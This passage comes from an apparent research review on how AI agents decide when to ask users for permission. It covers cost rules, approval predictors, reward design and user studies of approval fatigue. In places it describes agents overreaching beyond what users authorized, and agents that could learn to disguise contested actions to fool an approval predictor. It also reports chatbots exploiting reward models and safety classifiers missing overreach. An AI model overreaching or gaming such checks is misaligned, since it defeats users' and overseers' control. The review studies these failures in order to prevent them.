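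Yadav repeated the comparison with 15 combinations of penalties, and confidence did better than the spread in 12. The spread did better only when missing a toxic comment was penalized just twice as heavily as wrongly removing a harmless one. This fits the derivation, since disagreement is a better guide when the two mistakes carry similar penalties.

The spread did not detect disagreement reliably across datasets and models. On a smaller set of 435 comments that several models scored, its lead over confidence shrank to 0.607 against 0.562, and confidence was the better cue for the specialized toxicity models. On the hate-speech data from another platform (7,599 comments), the spread's AUC fell to 0.52. Yadav attributes this to construct shift, because the sub-questions no longer matched what people disagreed about. The original data support this explanation, since the spread over three questions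 about sarcasm, coded language and personal targets also scored only 0.52 there. An agent would need sub-questions that match the sources of disagreement about scope, perhaps whether the action is reversible or who else will see the result.

These results concern moderation, not agents, and test only part of the argument. Within each combination of penalties, a given type of mistake carried the same penalty for every comment. An agent's mistakes range from a misplaced thumbnail to a lost database, so ignoring the stakes would probably do more damage with an agent than it did in Yadav's test.

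### Rival cues for asking

The closest alternative to the cost rule turns out to be the same rule in a more general form. Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (2026), in *Act or Clarify?*, propose that people ask when their expected regret is high. Expected regret is how much a person stands to lose, on average, by choosing now instead of with full information. For a scope decision, full information would reduce the cost to zero, so the expected regret is the cost of the better guess:

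min{(1 − *p*)*H*, *pB*}.

Asking when this exceeds *c* gives exactly the range derived above.

In their first experiment, 125 people imagined situations such as a customer asking a bartender, "What drinks do you have?" When the bar had eight drinks, participants asked a clarifying question more often if they didn't know which kind the customer preferred. When it had four, they tended to list them all. Uncertainty about the customer's goal mattered less because a short answer worked for either goal. An agent often has a similar option. Suppose moving a thumbnail to the trash has an expected harm of 0.25, and the user's annoyance that the disk space wasn't freed adds 0.5. If the total of 0.75 is less than the burden of asking about permanent deletion, the agent should move the thumbnail to the trash without asking.

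In the second experiment, 118 people rated how likely they were to ask, from 0 to 100, after instructions such as "Get me a pot from the cabinet!" Going from one possible cabinet to two raised the rating by about 20 points, but adding a third made no difference. Making a mistake more serious, for example breaking down the wrong door instead of opening the wrong cabinet, added only about 4.5 points. These are ratings of imagined scenes, but they suggest that people respond more to whether there is any doubt than to the stakes. An agent that only copied when people ask might give the stakes too little weight.

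#### Value of information

Some questions have more than two answers, and some answers resolve only part of the doubt. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) handles these cases by having a language model imagine the possible answers to a question. The value of the question is the expected value of the agent's best decision after hearing the answer, minus the value of its best decision now. The agent asks the most valuable question if its value exceeds *c*. A question has no value if every answer would lead to the same action, however uncertain the agent is about the answer.

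The researchers compared this method with simpler rules on guessing games, flight recommendations and online shopping. It matched or beat the best of them in 18 of 20 conditions, even though the researchers had tuned the simpler rules for each task and cost. The table shows the results for one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, on a mixture of guessing animals and diagnosing illnesses, where a correct diagnosis was worth ten times as much as a correct animal guess.

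| Cost of a question | Best tuned rule | Score of that rule | Score with value of information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Ask until 90% confident | 8.30 | 8.64 |
| 0.02 | Ask until 90% confident | 6.88 | 7.72 |
| 0.05 | Always ask five questions | 3.65 | 5.01 |
| 0.10 | Ask until 50% confident | 2.28 | 1.38 |
| 0.20 | Never ask | 0 | −0.96 |

When the cost per question was high, at 0.20, the method did worse than it would have by never asking, so it must have overestimated the value of the answers. Its probability estimates for the right answer came from the language model itself and were less well calibrated for diagnoses than for animals. A predictor trained on people's votes could help here, because deciding whether to ask by value of information still requires a good estimate of *p*.

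*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) compares a similar method with two that try to reduce uncertainty for its own sake, one of which asks until entropy falls below a threshold. On ambiguous factual questions, all three gave answers of similar quality, but with GPT-5.4-mini the other two asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many clarifying questions. The method also asked less when the simulated user could correct a wrong answer, relying on the corrections instead. An agent could treat reversible actions, such as moving a file to the trash, in the same way if the user is likely to notice a mistake.

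#### Uncertainty about tool arguments

An agent acts by calling tools with particular arguments, such as a file name or a date. *Structured Uncertainty guided Clarification for LLM Agents* (Suri, Mathur and colleagues, 2026) calculates the value of information over these arguments. If two files called final_report.pdf would fit the request, the agent is uncertain about one argument, and asking about it has a clear value. The paper's agent did better than strong baselines on ambiguous tasks while asking 1.5 to 2.7 times fewer questions.

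This approach works better when the agent lacks facts than when it lacks permission. Sometimes a tool argument can represent permission, such as a "permanent" setting on the delete tool. But a method that only compares arguments won't detect cases where the agent shouldn't call the tool at all.

#### Separate scores for the action and the request

Matsnev had agents report their confidence in the next action along with a score for the request, from 0 if it has exactly one correct interpretation to 1 if critical details are missing. The agent asks a question when the request score reaches 0.5. This takes little extra computation because the agent produces both numbers in the same response as the action.

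Neither score accounts for the stakes. "Clean up generated files in my Downloads folder" is equally incomplete whether the agent plans to move the files to the trash or delete them permanently. The agents were also overconfident with every model and method tested, and the extra instructions seemed to distract them slightly from the task. Average success was 28.6% with a single confidence score that the agents didn't keep in memory, and 27.0% with the two scores. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* gives another reason to be cautious about confidence scores. On simulated customer-service tasks, three common measures predicted agent failure with AUCs between 0.47 and 0.69.

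### Setting the thresholds

If the predicted approval shares are well calibrated, the developer can calculate the thresholds from estimates of how bad each outcome would be. Making these estimates for every action separately is impractical, but a developer could make them for broad classes of action, such as reversible file changes, permanent deletions and messages to other people.

Before relying on the result, the developer should check it on held-out actions. If *k* of *n* annotators approved an action, the loss is (1 − *k*/*n*)*H* for taking it, (*k*/*n*)*B* for leaving it undone, and *c* for asking. The developer applies a pair of thresholds to the predictions, adds up the losses from the resulting decisions, and repeats this for other pairs to find the one with the lowest total.

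For example, suppose the predictor estimates an approval share between 0.75 and 0.8 for each of 200 proposals to move files to the trash, but 90% of the annotators' votes on these proposals are in favour. With the costs used above, the agent would ask about all of them, at a cost of 1 each, although acting would cost only 0.5 on average. The developer should lower the threshold for acting to 0.75 or, better, correct the predictions so that these proposals get a share of about 0.9.

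These losses are linear in *k*/*n*, so even one vote per action gives an unbiased estimate of the average loss. A log of users' answers to an agent's questions can supply single votes, but only for the actions the agent chose to ask about. To learn about the rest, the developer would have to ask about a random sample of the actions the agent would normally carry out alone.

Thresholds chosen because they did best on one set of actions will look slightly better on that set than they really are. A second held-out set gives a fairer estimate. Both sets should resemble the actions the agent will meet in use, since a predictor may be less accurate on unfamiliar ones.

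Thresholds don't transfer well between models. In Matsnev's household tasks, GPT-5.1's F1 for asking was 0.735 when it asked at scores of 0.25 or above, but only 0.071 when the threshold was 0.75. DeepSeek-v3.2-exp did best with a threshold of 0.75, where its F1 was 0.878, compared with 0.707 at 0.25. Dong and colleagues found that the best confidence threshold also changes with the cost of a question. The cost rule makes this change easier to handle because *p* is separate from the costs. If a user enters a meeting and questions become more disruptive, the developer can raise *c* without changing the predictor.

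### Keeping the comparison outside the model

One could also give the model the approval share and let it decide whether to ask. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) tested how eight models make such decisions. The models predicted human decisions such as loan approvals and hotel cancellations, then chose whether to act on the prediction or pass the case to a person. Each prompt stated how accurate the prediction was likely to be.

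When given no information about costs, GPT-5-mini tended to go ahead once the stated accuracy passed about 53%, while GPT-5-nano needed about 91%. The fitted trend for Llama 3.3 70B implied it would pass on more than half of its cases even at 100% accuracy. Neither a model's size nor its family predicted its threshold.

The researchers then told two models that a wrong decision was four times as bad as passing the case on, which makes the correct threshold 1 − 1/4 = 75%. With additional reasoning, GPT-5-mini chose correctly in 87.1% of cases and Qwen3.5-9B in 78.8%. Without the additional reasoning, this information helped GPT-5-mini but barely changed Qwen's results. Both models are fairly small, and the strongest current ones may do better. But the harness can compare two numbers without error in one line of code, so there is little reason to leave the comparison to the model.

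### How errors in the approval share affect decisions

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that a constant bias in the probability has the same effect as moving the threshold. If the predictor overestimates *p* by 0.05, an agent that should act only above 0.8 acts above 0.75. The extra expected cost is at most the bias multiplied by *H*. This maximum is 0.05 × 5 = 0.25 for moving a thumbnail to the trash, a quarter of the cost of a question, and 0.05 × 100 = 5 for permanent deletion.

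Underestimating *p* is less dangerous as long as the agent asks, because the loss from a needless question is at most *c*. But if the estimate falls below the lower threshold, the agent will skip something the user wanted without telling them.

Random errors don't cancel out either. Suppose 100 permanent deletions all have a true approval share of 0.9, and the predictor gives half of them 0.8 and the other half 1.0. Its average prediction is right, but the agent asks about only the first 50, at a loss of 1 each, and carries out the other 50 at an expected loss of 10 each. The average expected loss is 5.5, whereas asking about all 100 would make it 1. Recalibration on held-out votes would fix this example by replacing the prediction of 1.0 with the observed average of 0.9, so the agent would ask about all 100.

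Recalibration often helps only partly. In Yadav's study, it reduced the average calibration error on an ordinary sample of comments from 0.33 to 0.13. An error of 0.13 may be tolerable when the threshold for acting is 0.8, but it's far too large when the threshold is 0.99.

Estimates that are accurate on average can also be far too high for some cases and far too low for others. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju inferred from GPT-5-mini's decisions that it estimated its own accuracy at 80% overall, close to the actual 78%. But in individual groups of cases, its estimate ranged from 38 points too low to 27 points too high. A predictor of approval could similarly give estimates that are too low for calendar changes and too high for permanent deletions. A developer should therefore check calibration separately for each class of stakes, especially among predictions high enough for the agent to act without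 asking.

This check requires many careful votes when the harm is great. To be 95% confident that a group of permanent deletions has an average approval share of at least 0.99, a developer would need 299 independent votes with no objections. If annotators mistakenly reject 2% of the actions they approve of, even an action that everyone accepts will have a measured share of only 0.98, and the agent will always ask about it.

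An agent that predicts approval can therefore skip many questions about actions that are easy to undo, but few about actions that are hard or impossible to undo. For permanent deletions, standing permission from the user or a safer substitute, such as moving files to the trash, would probably avoid more questions than a more accurate predictor.

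## Training the agent to ask where people would disagree

A developer could use annotators' votes about scope in a separate check on each action, in the examples the agent learns to imitate, or in the reward it receives for its decisions. No published agent appears to have been trained on predicted disagreement about scope in any of these ways. The nearest work is *Preference Is Not Permission* (2026), which studies agents that shop for their users. Fifteen annotators labelled 270 cases with the most an agent could do without checking with the user, and the dataset keeps all four or five labels for each case. Agreement was low (alpha of about 0.25). The paper uses the votes to measure how far existing models overreach or hold back too much, but a developer could also train an agent on them.

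### A separate predictor

The simplest design doesn't change the agent. The harness intercepts each proposed action, sends it to a predictor with the request and context, and applies the cost rule to the predicted approval share. This requires a set of votes, a trained predictor and a harness that can pause the agent. The developer can change the costs or retrain the predictor without changing the agent, and the agent can't skip the check.

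*Agents' Last Doubt* (2026) describes a controller, SURE-Act, that guides an agent in a similar way without changing the agent itself. The researchers save the state of a simulated environment at a decision point and try several kinds of step from there, such as asking the user, searching for information or making a reversible change. The controller learns from the outcomes which kind of step works best. Its estimates include the cost of each interaction and the probability that an irreversible action goes through without the required authorization. The environment determines which actions require authorization. For questions of scope, votes would have to determine this instead.

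### Supervised training on soft labels

A developer could instead fine-tune the agent on labelled scenarios, with the vote proportions as targets. This can go wrong if the targets only cover "act" and "do not act". Suppose ten annotators split 6 to 4 in favour of an action. The loss is lowest when the agent acts with probability 0.6, so the trained agent would copy the disagreement, acting in six runs out of ten and holding back in the other four, and would never ask.

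One remedy is to train the agent to state the approval share before each action and let the harness decide whether to ask. Another is to apply the cost rule to the votes before training and use the result as the label, so that the 6-to-4 action becomes an example of asking. The second option needs no extra step when the agent runs, but changing the costs would mean retraining the model.

Imitation may also be too weak to teach an agent to ask. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, fine-tuned models on example dialogues that included clarifying questions. On their main test, the fine-tuned models gave better answers than an untrained model that answered directly, but they never asked a question. They began to ask only after reinforcement learning.

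### A reward based on the votes

In reinforcement learning, the agent attempts each task several times, and training makes the attempts with higher rewards more likely. The cost rule can supply the reward. Let *v* be the share of annotators who approved the action. As before, *H* is the harm of an unwanted action, *B* is the benefit lost by skipping a wanted one, and *c* is the burden of a question. The table uses the earlier invented values for moving a file to the trash (*H* = 5, *B* = 4, *c* = 1).

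| Decision | Reward | Votes 6 to 4 | Votes 10 to 0 | Either action, majority label only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act | −(1 − *v*)*H* | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Ask | −*c* | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Leave undone | −*vB* | −2.4 | −4 | −4 |

With the vote proportions, the agent does best by asking about the first action and carrying out the second. A majority label sets *v* to 1 for both, so acting earns 0 and asking earns −*c*. Acting is therefore always better if asking is even slightly burdensome. A bonus for asking wouldn't solve this, because the two actions would still have identical rewards and the agent would learn to ask about both or neither.

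The training algorithm can undo the benefit of keeping the votes. GRPO, a common method, groups all attempts at one task and scales each reward by subtracting the group's average and dividing by its standard deviation. Suppose half the attempts act and half ask, and the reward uses one randomly drawn vote for the whole group. If the vote is an approval, acting scores +1 after scaling and asking scores −1. If it is an objection, the scores are reversed, however large *H* is. For the 6-to-4 action, acting averages 0.6 − 0.4 = +0.2, so the agent learns to act, as it would from a majority label.

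Using all ten votes fixes this example but can still fail when the action is more dangerous. If 95% of people approve of a permanent deletion with *H* = 100, acting has an expected loss of 5 and the agent should ask. But ten annotators will all approve about 60% of the time, and acting then scores +1. It scores −1 the other 40% of the time, so the average again favours acting. Not dividing by the standard deviation avoids the problem in both examples, because a rare but serious objection then keeps its full weight.

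Some training methods discard disputed cases on purpose. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), two AI judges score each attempt, and if they strongly disagree, the attempt receives the average reward of the others in its group, so the model learns nothing from it. This makes sense if disagreement means the score is unreliable, but for questions of scope it has the same drawback as dropping disputed items from a benchmark. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) comes closer to a vote-based reward by discounting the reward where annotators disagree, but its three annotators are simulated, and one is designed to rate erratically.

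### Reward models that keep the disagreement

An agent in training will propose actions nobody has voted on, so a model has to estimate the reward for those actions. Chatbot developers face the same problem and train a reward model on people's choices between pairs of responses. The standard reward model gives each response a single score *r* and predicts that a person will prefer response A to response B with probability 1/(1 + e^(−(*r*_A − *r*_B))).

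Giving each response a single score does not show where annotators disagree. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined two datasets with several annotators per pair of responses and found that preferences diverged on 39% of pairs in one and 24% in the other. Standard reward models scored the two responses about as far apart on these pairs as on pairs where annotators agreed. The gap between the scores was slightly worse than guessing at detecting divergence, with an AUC of 0.40 to 0.49.

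Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, had already proposed predicting a distribution of scores for each response. In one version, the model outputs a mean *μ* and a standard deviation *σ*, and the probability that people prefer A to B is

Φ((*μ*_A − *μ*_B)/√(*σ*_A² + *σ*_B²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The researchers tested the idea on comparisons that annotators had made for two different purposes, half of them judging helpfulness and half harmlessness, without telling the model which was which. A response with detailed but dangerous instructions does well on one standard and badly on the other, so its distribution should be wide.

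Ranking responses by the bottom 1% of the distribution instead of the mean penalizes such responses. In the version that predicts a probability for each of several fixed scores, this reduced the share of adversarial prompts on which the model preferred the harmful response from 32.1% to 13.4%, while accuracy on harmless prompts stayed at 66.2%. An agent trained on a low percentile would similarly avoid actions that a minority strongly rejects, but it would learn to ask only if asking had its own reward, such as −*c*.

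Distributional models detect disagreement better than single scores, but not well. The ones Zhang and colleagues trained reached AUCs of 0.55 to 0.65. One difficulty is that comparisons alone don't determine how wide the distributions should be. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) points out that doubling every mean and standard deviation leaves all the predicted preferences unchanged.

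Their solution is to add two coarse labels for each response, saying whether it exceeds a low threshold *τ*₁ and a high threshold *τ*₂. If *z*₁ and *z*₂ are the values at which Φ equals the shares of people who place the response above each threshold, then

*σ* = (*τ*₂ − *τ*₁)/(*z*₁ − *z*₂) and *μ* = *τ*₁ + *σz*₁.

For scope, the two labels could be "this is acceptable" and "this is acceptable without asking me", if both answers reflect one underlying scale. Suppose the thresholds for these labels are 0 and 1, respectively. If 98% of people accept an action and 50% would allow it without a question, *μ* is 1 and *σ* is about 0.5. If only 84% accept it and the other figure stays at 50%, *μ* is still 1 but *σ* is about 1. The average alone would not distinguish these two actions, although eight times as many people reject the second one.

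When Fang and colleagues used a reward model trained on majority labels for reinforcement learning, the chatbot soon learned to exploit the reward model's errors. The same happened with a reward model that had means and deviations but no coarse labels, while the versions with coarse labels remained stable. These labels came from other AI models instead of people, and another reward model evaluated the results.

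A normal distribution has only one peak, so it fits poorly when half of people love a response and half hate it. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) presents a model that generates a sample of possible scores, so it can represent a distribution of any shape. Its samples formed separate clusters for 63.2% of responses that had received both high and low helpfulness ratings, but also for 37.6% of those whose ratings were close together. An agent that asked whenever the samples formed separate clusters would therefore ask many needless questions.

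Wang and colleagues also trained a chatbot with this reward model. It scored 74.8 on a standard conversation test, slightly higher than the 73.6 scored by a chatbot trained with a single-score model. But the reward was the average of the sampled scores, so it gave the chatbot no direct information about how much people disagreed.

### How researchers train agents to ask

Reinforcement learning can teach models to ask useful questions. CIGAsk, the method that Li and colleagues developed, has a model answer questions about financial tables, text passages and general knowledge. Someone might ask for "the operating loss carryforward amount" when the table lists one for 2018 and another for 2019. The reward has three parts:

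1. The accuracy of the final answer.
2. A reward for each clarifying question, based on how much the simulated user's reply raises the probability that a fixed copy of the model gives to the correct answer. This is the question's information gain.
3. A bonus of 0.3 for asking about a query labelled ambiguous, and a penalty of 0.3 for failing to ask about one or for asking about a clear one.

On the financial questions, the larger of two trained models asked for clarification on 87.3% of ambiguous queries and 26.0% of clear ones. Its answers scored 0.795 for word overlap with the correct answer, up from 0.581 after supervised training alone.

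The third part could be adapted to votes by replacing the yes-or-no label with *s*, the share of annotators who think the agent should check first. Asking then earns 0.3*s* − 0.3(1 − *s*) on average, and not asking earns −0.3*s*, so this part favours asking whenever *s* exceeds one third. With a majority label, it favours asking only when *s* exceeds one half.

Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, trained a small separate model to ask questions on behalf of a customer-service agent. The model's reward for a question is the increase in the probability it assigns to the user's true goal after the reply, and asking nothing earns zero. Across five agents, the average task completion rate rose from 23.6% to 27.3%, while the average number of steps rose only from 24.6 to 24.9. An untrained model several times larger asked about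 twice as many questions and slightly lowered the completion rate, to 23.0%.

*SpeakRL* (Acikgoz, Oh and colleagues, 2025) rewarded a model for asking clarifying questions in the right format and for the quality of those questions, as scored by an AI judge. The share of booking tasks completed rose from 25.6% to 46.2%, even though the model earned no reward for completing a task. *StateAlign* (2026) does reward completion, but gives zero if the agent acts before it has the information it needs. Each step before the action also reduces the reward by a fifth, which discourages unnecessary questions but still leaves the agent better off asking necessary ones.

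The choice of judge affects what an agent learns. Zhang and colleagues had an AI judge score responses to underspecified prompts. Responses that covered several interpretations averaged 8.48 out of 10, while those that asked for clarification averaged 6.94. An agent trained on these scores would learn to ask less. Deng and colleagues found that training on an AI judge's scores for question quality worked worse than training on information gain. On airline tasks, which were not in the training data, success was 14.3% without any questions, 17.3% after training on information gain and 8.0% after training on the judge's scores.

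These methods mainly teach agents to find missing facts, such as which year or which restaurant the user means. Information gain is hard to apply to permission because calculating it requires a known answer or goal. If the simulated user's goal is recorded as "clean up generated files", neither a yes nor a no to permanent deletion makes that text much more probable. The agent therefore gets almost no reward for asking, even though the reply determines whether it may delete the files. To train agents to ask about permission, a simulated user would need a stored list of what it does and doesn't permit, and real annotators' votes could make these lists realistic.

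*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) uses worked examples and then reinforcement learning to train agents to choose the tool with the fewest privileges that can still do the job. This could prevent some overreach without the agent having to ask, but an agent can also overreach with a tool it needs.

### Judging an action is not the same as taking it

An agent may predict that people would disagree about an action and still not ask. Pochampally gave the ten models 48 of the DelegationBench scenarios in two forms. In one, the model saw a proposed action and chose how to respond. In the other, it had to carry out the user's request with simulated tools and could ask a question at any point.

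Every model asked less often when it used tools. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%, and Gemini 3.6 Flash's fell from 40.0% to 6.7%. These two models had agreed with the annotators most often, so matching people's judgments didn't ensure that a model would ask.

The cause is unknown because the two forms differ in several ways. In the tool version, the model must come up with the action itself, the response format is different, and nothing in the prompt mentions permission. Some models may also have chosen a milder action that didn't require asking. This was probably uncommon among calls to the expected tool, since two reviewers estimated that about 95% of those calls carried out the intended action.

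The judgments were still partly informative. Each model tended to call the expected tool more often in scenarios where it had been more willing to act when judging, with correlations between 0.41 and 0.75. However, how often a model asked did not carry over from its judgments to its actions.

Training may improve an agent's answers about when to ask permission without changing what it does with tools. This is a strong reason to prefer a separate predictor, at least at first, because a harness that checks every action doesn't rely on the agent to think of asking. Supervised training on described scenarios is the design most exposed to this problem. Reinforcement learning should do better if the agent is rewarded for what it does while using tools. In either case, the developer should measure how often the agent asks during real tasks, before and after training.

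### Over-asking and disguised actions

Training can also make an agent ask too often. CIGAsk asks a question on 26.0% of clear queries, and only about 16% of the queries in that dataset are ambiguous. Out of 1,000 queries, it would ask on roughly 140 ambiguous ones and 218 clear ones, so about 60% of its questions would be unnecessary. Most of an agent's everyday actions are probably uncontroversial too, so even a low rate of needless questions would lead to many unnecessary interruptions.

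DelegationBench shows a similar trade-off between models. GPT-5.6 Sol acted in 54.8% of the cases where most annotators would have held back, and held back in 19.4% of the cases where most would have acted. For Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the figures were 20.2% and 29.0%. Training that only makes an agent more willing to ask could move it from Sol's pattern towards Flash-Lite's without making it better at telling the two kinds of case apart. Developers should therefore separately measure how often the agent asks about actions that at least 95% of annotators approve.

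An agent rewarded by a predictor may also learn to make its actions look uncontroversial. It could describe permanently deleting files as "removing stale items", or split one contested action into five small steps that each seem harmless. The predicted approval share would rise, even though people who understood the action would be as divided as before. No study appears to have tested this for scope, but Fang and colleagues saw failures of the same general kind during reinforcement learning.

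The agent might instead choose a less controversial action, such as moving the files to the trash, which is what the developer wants. To reward this without rewarding a change of wording, the developer should give the predictor the tool call and its likely effects, but not the agent's description of them. The predictor should also evaluate related steps together. During training, the developer can collect new votes on a sample of the agent's own actions, particularly those with high predicted approval, and retrain the predictor if people are more divided than predicted.

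The same wording could mislead the user when the agent asks for approval. The system in *Authorization Closure Graph* (2026) prevents this by having a separate program write the request from the exact action and the current state of the data. If the action or its consequences change, the user has to approve it again.

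## What asking achieves once the agent has asked

The cost rule assumes that the user answers questions correctly. But people approve many requests they have barely read, and predicting disagreement does little good if the user then allows whatever the agent proposes.

### How often people approve overreach

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an imaginary assistant through a scripted day of 18 actions. Eleven actions, such as booking a ride to the airport, were necessary for the user's stated goals. The other seven were overreach, such as reading the user's private messages or buying a lounge pass.

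Participants used one of three permission designs. In one, they decided on every action. In another, a model allowed eight actions and asked the participant about the other ten, which included all seven cases of overreach. In the last, participants first set a standing rule ("allow", "ask" or "never") for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information.

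| Design | People | Questions per person | Overreach approved when asked | Overreach blocked in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participant decides everything | 34 | 18.0 | 40% | 60% |
| Model chooses what to ask | 44 | 10.0 | 46% | 54% |
| Participant sets standing rules | 35 | 10.9 | 67% | 40% |

The standing rules protected people least, mainly because participants set 114 of the 140 rules to "ask", which put off the decision until the agent proposed an action. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group, participants had approved 133 when asked, and "allow" rules permitted the other 15. In 56 cases, the agent asked about a kind of overreach that the participant had earlier said it should never commit, and participants approved the action in 24 of them.

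If a user decides on the spot that an unrequested action is a good idea, approving it is not a mistake, and asking has worked as intended. This probably explains why at least 84% of each group approved the call to the airport to confirm a flight. Excluding that call, the approval rates are still 32%, 40% and 61%.

The model's questions covered all the overreach and only three other actions, so they were close to a perfect predictor's. Participants still approved nearly half of the overreach. But nothing real was at stake, and the designs differed in several ways, so the study can't show why people with standing rules approved more. Those participants also saw only the actions their own rules had sent back to them.

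### Approvals in Claude Code

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most prompts probably concern routine commands, so this figure alone doesn't show that users are careless. To test whether people pay attention to the prompts, Anthropic had a research vendor pay 1,053 professional testers to do coding work, and replaced one prompt in each session with one for a clearly dangerous command.

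Only 143 testers (13.6%) blocked the command. Auto mode, in which a classifier, not the user, reviews actions, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers blocked about 17% of the commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Fatigue explains only part of the problem, because even fresh testers approved about five out of six dangerous commands. They may have been less careful than usual because they weren't working on their own projects. Anthropic was also assessing its own product, and published these results to explain why it was making auto mode the default.

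A clearly dangerous command is easier for a classifier to judge than an action that may or may not exceed what the user authorized. Anthropic's earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reported that the classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases of overreach and wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, a user who asks the agent to clean up a set of proposed code changes has not clearly agreed to let it overwrite the version history on the server. A predictor trained on people's votes about whether an action is within the scope of a request might help with this judgment, but nobody appears to have tested one.

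### Automating more or asking less often

One response to these figures is to automate most approvals, as Anthropic has done with auto mode. When its classifier blocks an action, Claude usually looks for a safer way or asks the user directly, and manual approval returns after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. The company examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Seriously harmful actions the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

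Another response is to ask so rarely that people read each question. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3% of permission requests. They evidently read some of what they are asked to approve, though they may also reject a plan because they prefer a different approach. Microsoft has argued that agents should refer only higher-impact or uncertain actions to a person, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

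*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulated a reviewer who is perfectly reliable for a certain number of requests and then gets steadily worse. With that number set at 25, 57% of dangerous actions got through when the system asked about every action, and 42% when it asked about 64% of them. Turan assumed the fatigue instead of measuring it in people, so a developer can't use the simulation to determine how many questions are too many.

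In Yan's results, people who answered ten questions approved slightly more overreach than people who answered eighteen. This suggests that asking fewer questions doesn't by itself make people careful, though eighteen questions may be too few to tire anyone.

### Ranking questions under a fixed budget

If users will read only a few questions, the agent has to choose which ones to ask. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on customer-service and shopping tasks, limiting agents to between one and three questions per task. Without a limit, agents asked 2.84 questions on average. The paper measured the burden on the user's attention by counting one point per question, plus up to one point if the question was hard to read and up to one more if it was avoidable, for instance because the user had already answered it. The limits reduced this burden by 36%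 to 73%, while the agents kept 86% to 94% of their task reward. Having the agent check each question against a record of the user's earlier answers reduced the burden by another 13%.

These results may not apply to requests for permission. Most of the questions were about missing details, and confirmations that the task's rules required didn't count towards the limit. The users were also simulated, so the experiment measured what a limit saves but not whether real people read more carefully when they get fewer questions.

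An agent could use a predictor of approval to rank permission questions. It should rank them by the loss each could prevent, not by how much people disagree. With the invented losses from the earlier Downloads folder example, if half of people would approve of moving a file to the trash, the agent's best guess without asking has an expected loss of 2. If 90% would approve of a permanent deletion, its best guess has an expected loss of 3.6. The agent should ask about the deletion first, even though people disagree about it much less.

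*Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) ranks AI-generated answers for review by how likely they are to be wrong, how severe the error would be, how many resources the review would take and how easily a reviewer could fix the error. Similarly, asking permission has little value if the user will approve the action regardless.

Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions in a week, 20 of them harmful, and the user approves 95% of harmful requests without reading them. Asking about everything stops only one harmful action. Now suppose the agent asks only the 50 highest-ranked questions, and these include 16 of the 20 harmful actions. (These figures are invented, apart from two of the refusal rates in the table.)

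| What the agent asks about | Harmful actions among the questions | Share of those the user refuses | Harmful actions stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 actions | 20 | 5% | 1 |
| Top 50, user no more careful | 16 | 5% | 0.8 |
| Top 50, user like Anthropic's testers early in a session | 16 | 17% | 2.7 |
| Top 50, user like Yan's participants who decided everything | 16 | 60% | 9.6 |

If the user remains just as careless, ranking avoids 950 interruptions but stops no more harm than asking about everything. It stops more once the user refuses at least 7% of the harmful requests. Even the most careful user in the table approves 6 of the 16 harmful requests the agent asks about, and the agent never asks about another four.

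Careless approval also changes when a question is worth asking at all. Let *a* be the share of unwanted actions that the user approves anyway. A question then has an expected cost of *c* + (1 − *p*)*aH*, because part of the harm gets through despite the question. Comparing this with the costs of acting and of leaving the action undone shows that asking can be the best option only if

*c*/*B* + *c*/*H* + *a* < 1.

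For the permanent deletion, where *c* is 1, *B* is 4 and *H* is 100, asking can be worthwhile only if *a* is below 0.74. With *a* at 0.95, the agent should never ask. It should delete the file if *p* is above about 0.96, and otherwise leave it alone or find a safer alternative. A developer who assumes users are attentive would have the agent ask whenever *p* is between 0.25 and 0.99, and nearly all the unwanted deletions it asked about would go ahead.

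### Questions that people can answer

Users may approve a harmful request because the question leaves out information they need to judge it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files. In 80 of them, users had turned on automatic approval, and in 31, the prompt was uninformative. For instance, a request to run a setup script looks routine but doesn't show what the script will do.

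Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested how much better information helps. In one of their examples, a user wants an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. The agent asks to send a file called report.csv to the auditor, which looks harmless, but it built the file from the raw invoices. Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe, using one of four displays:

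| What the request showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The action, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with the combined consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

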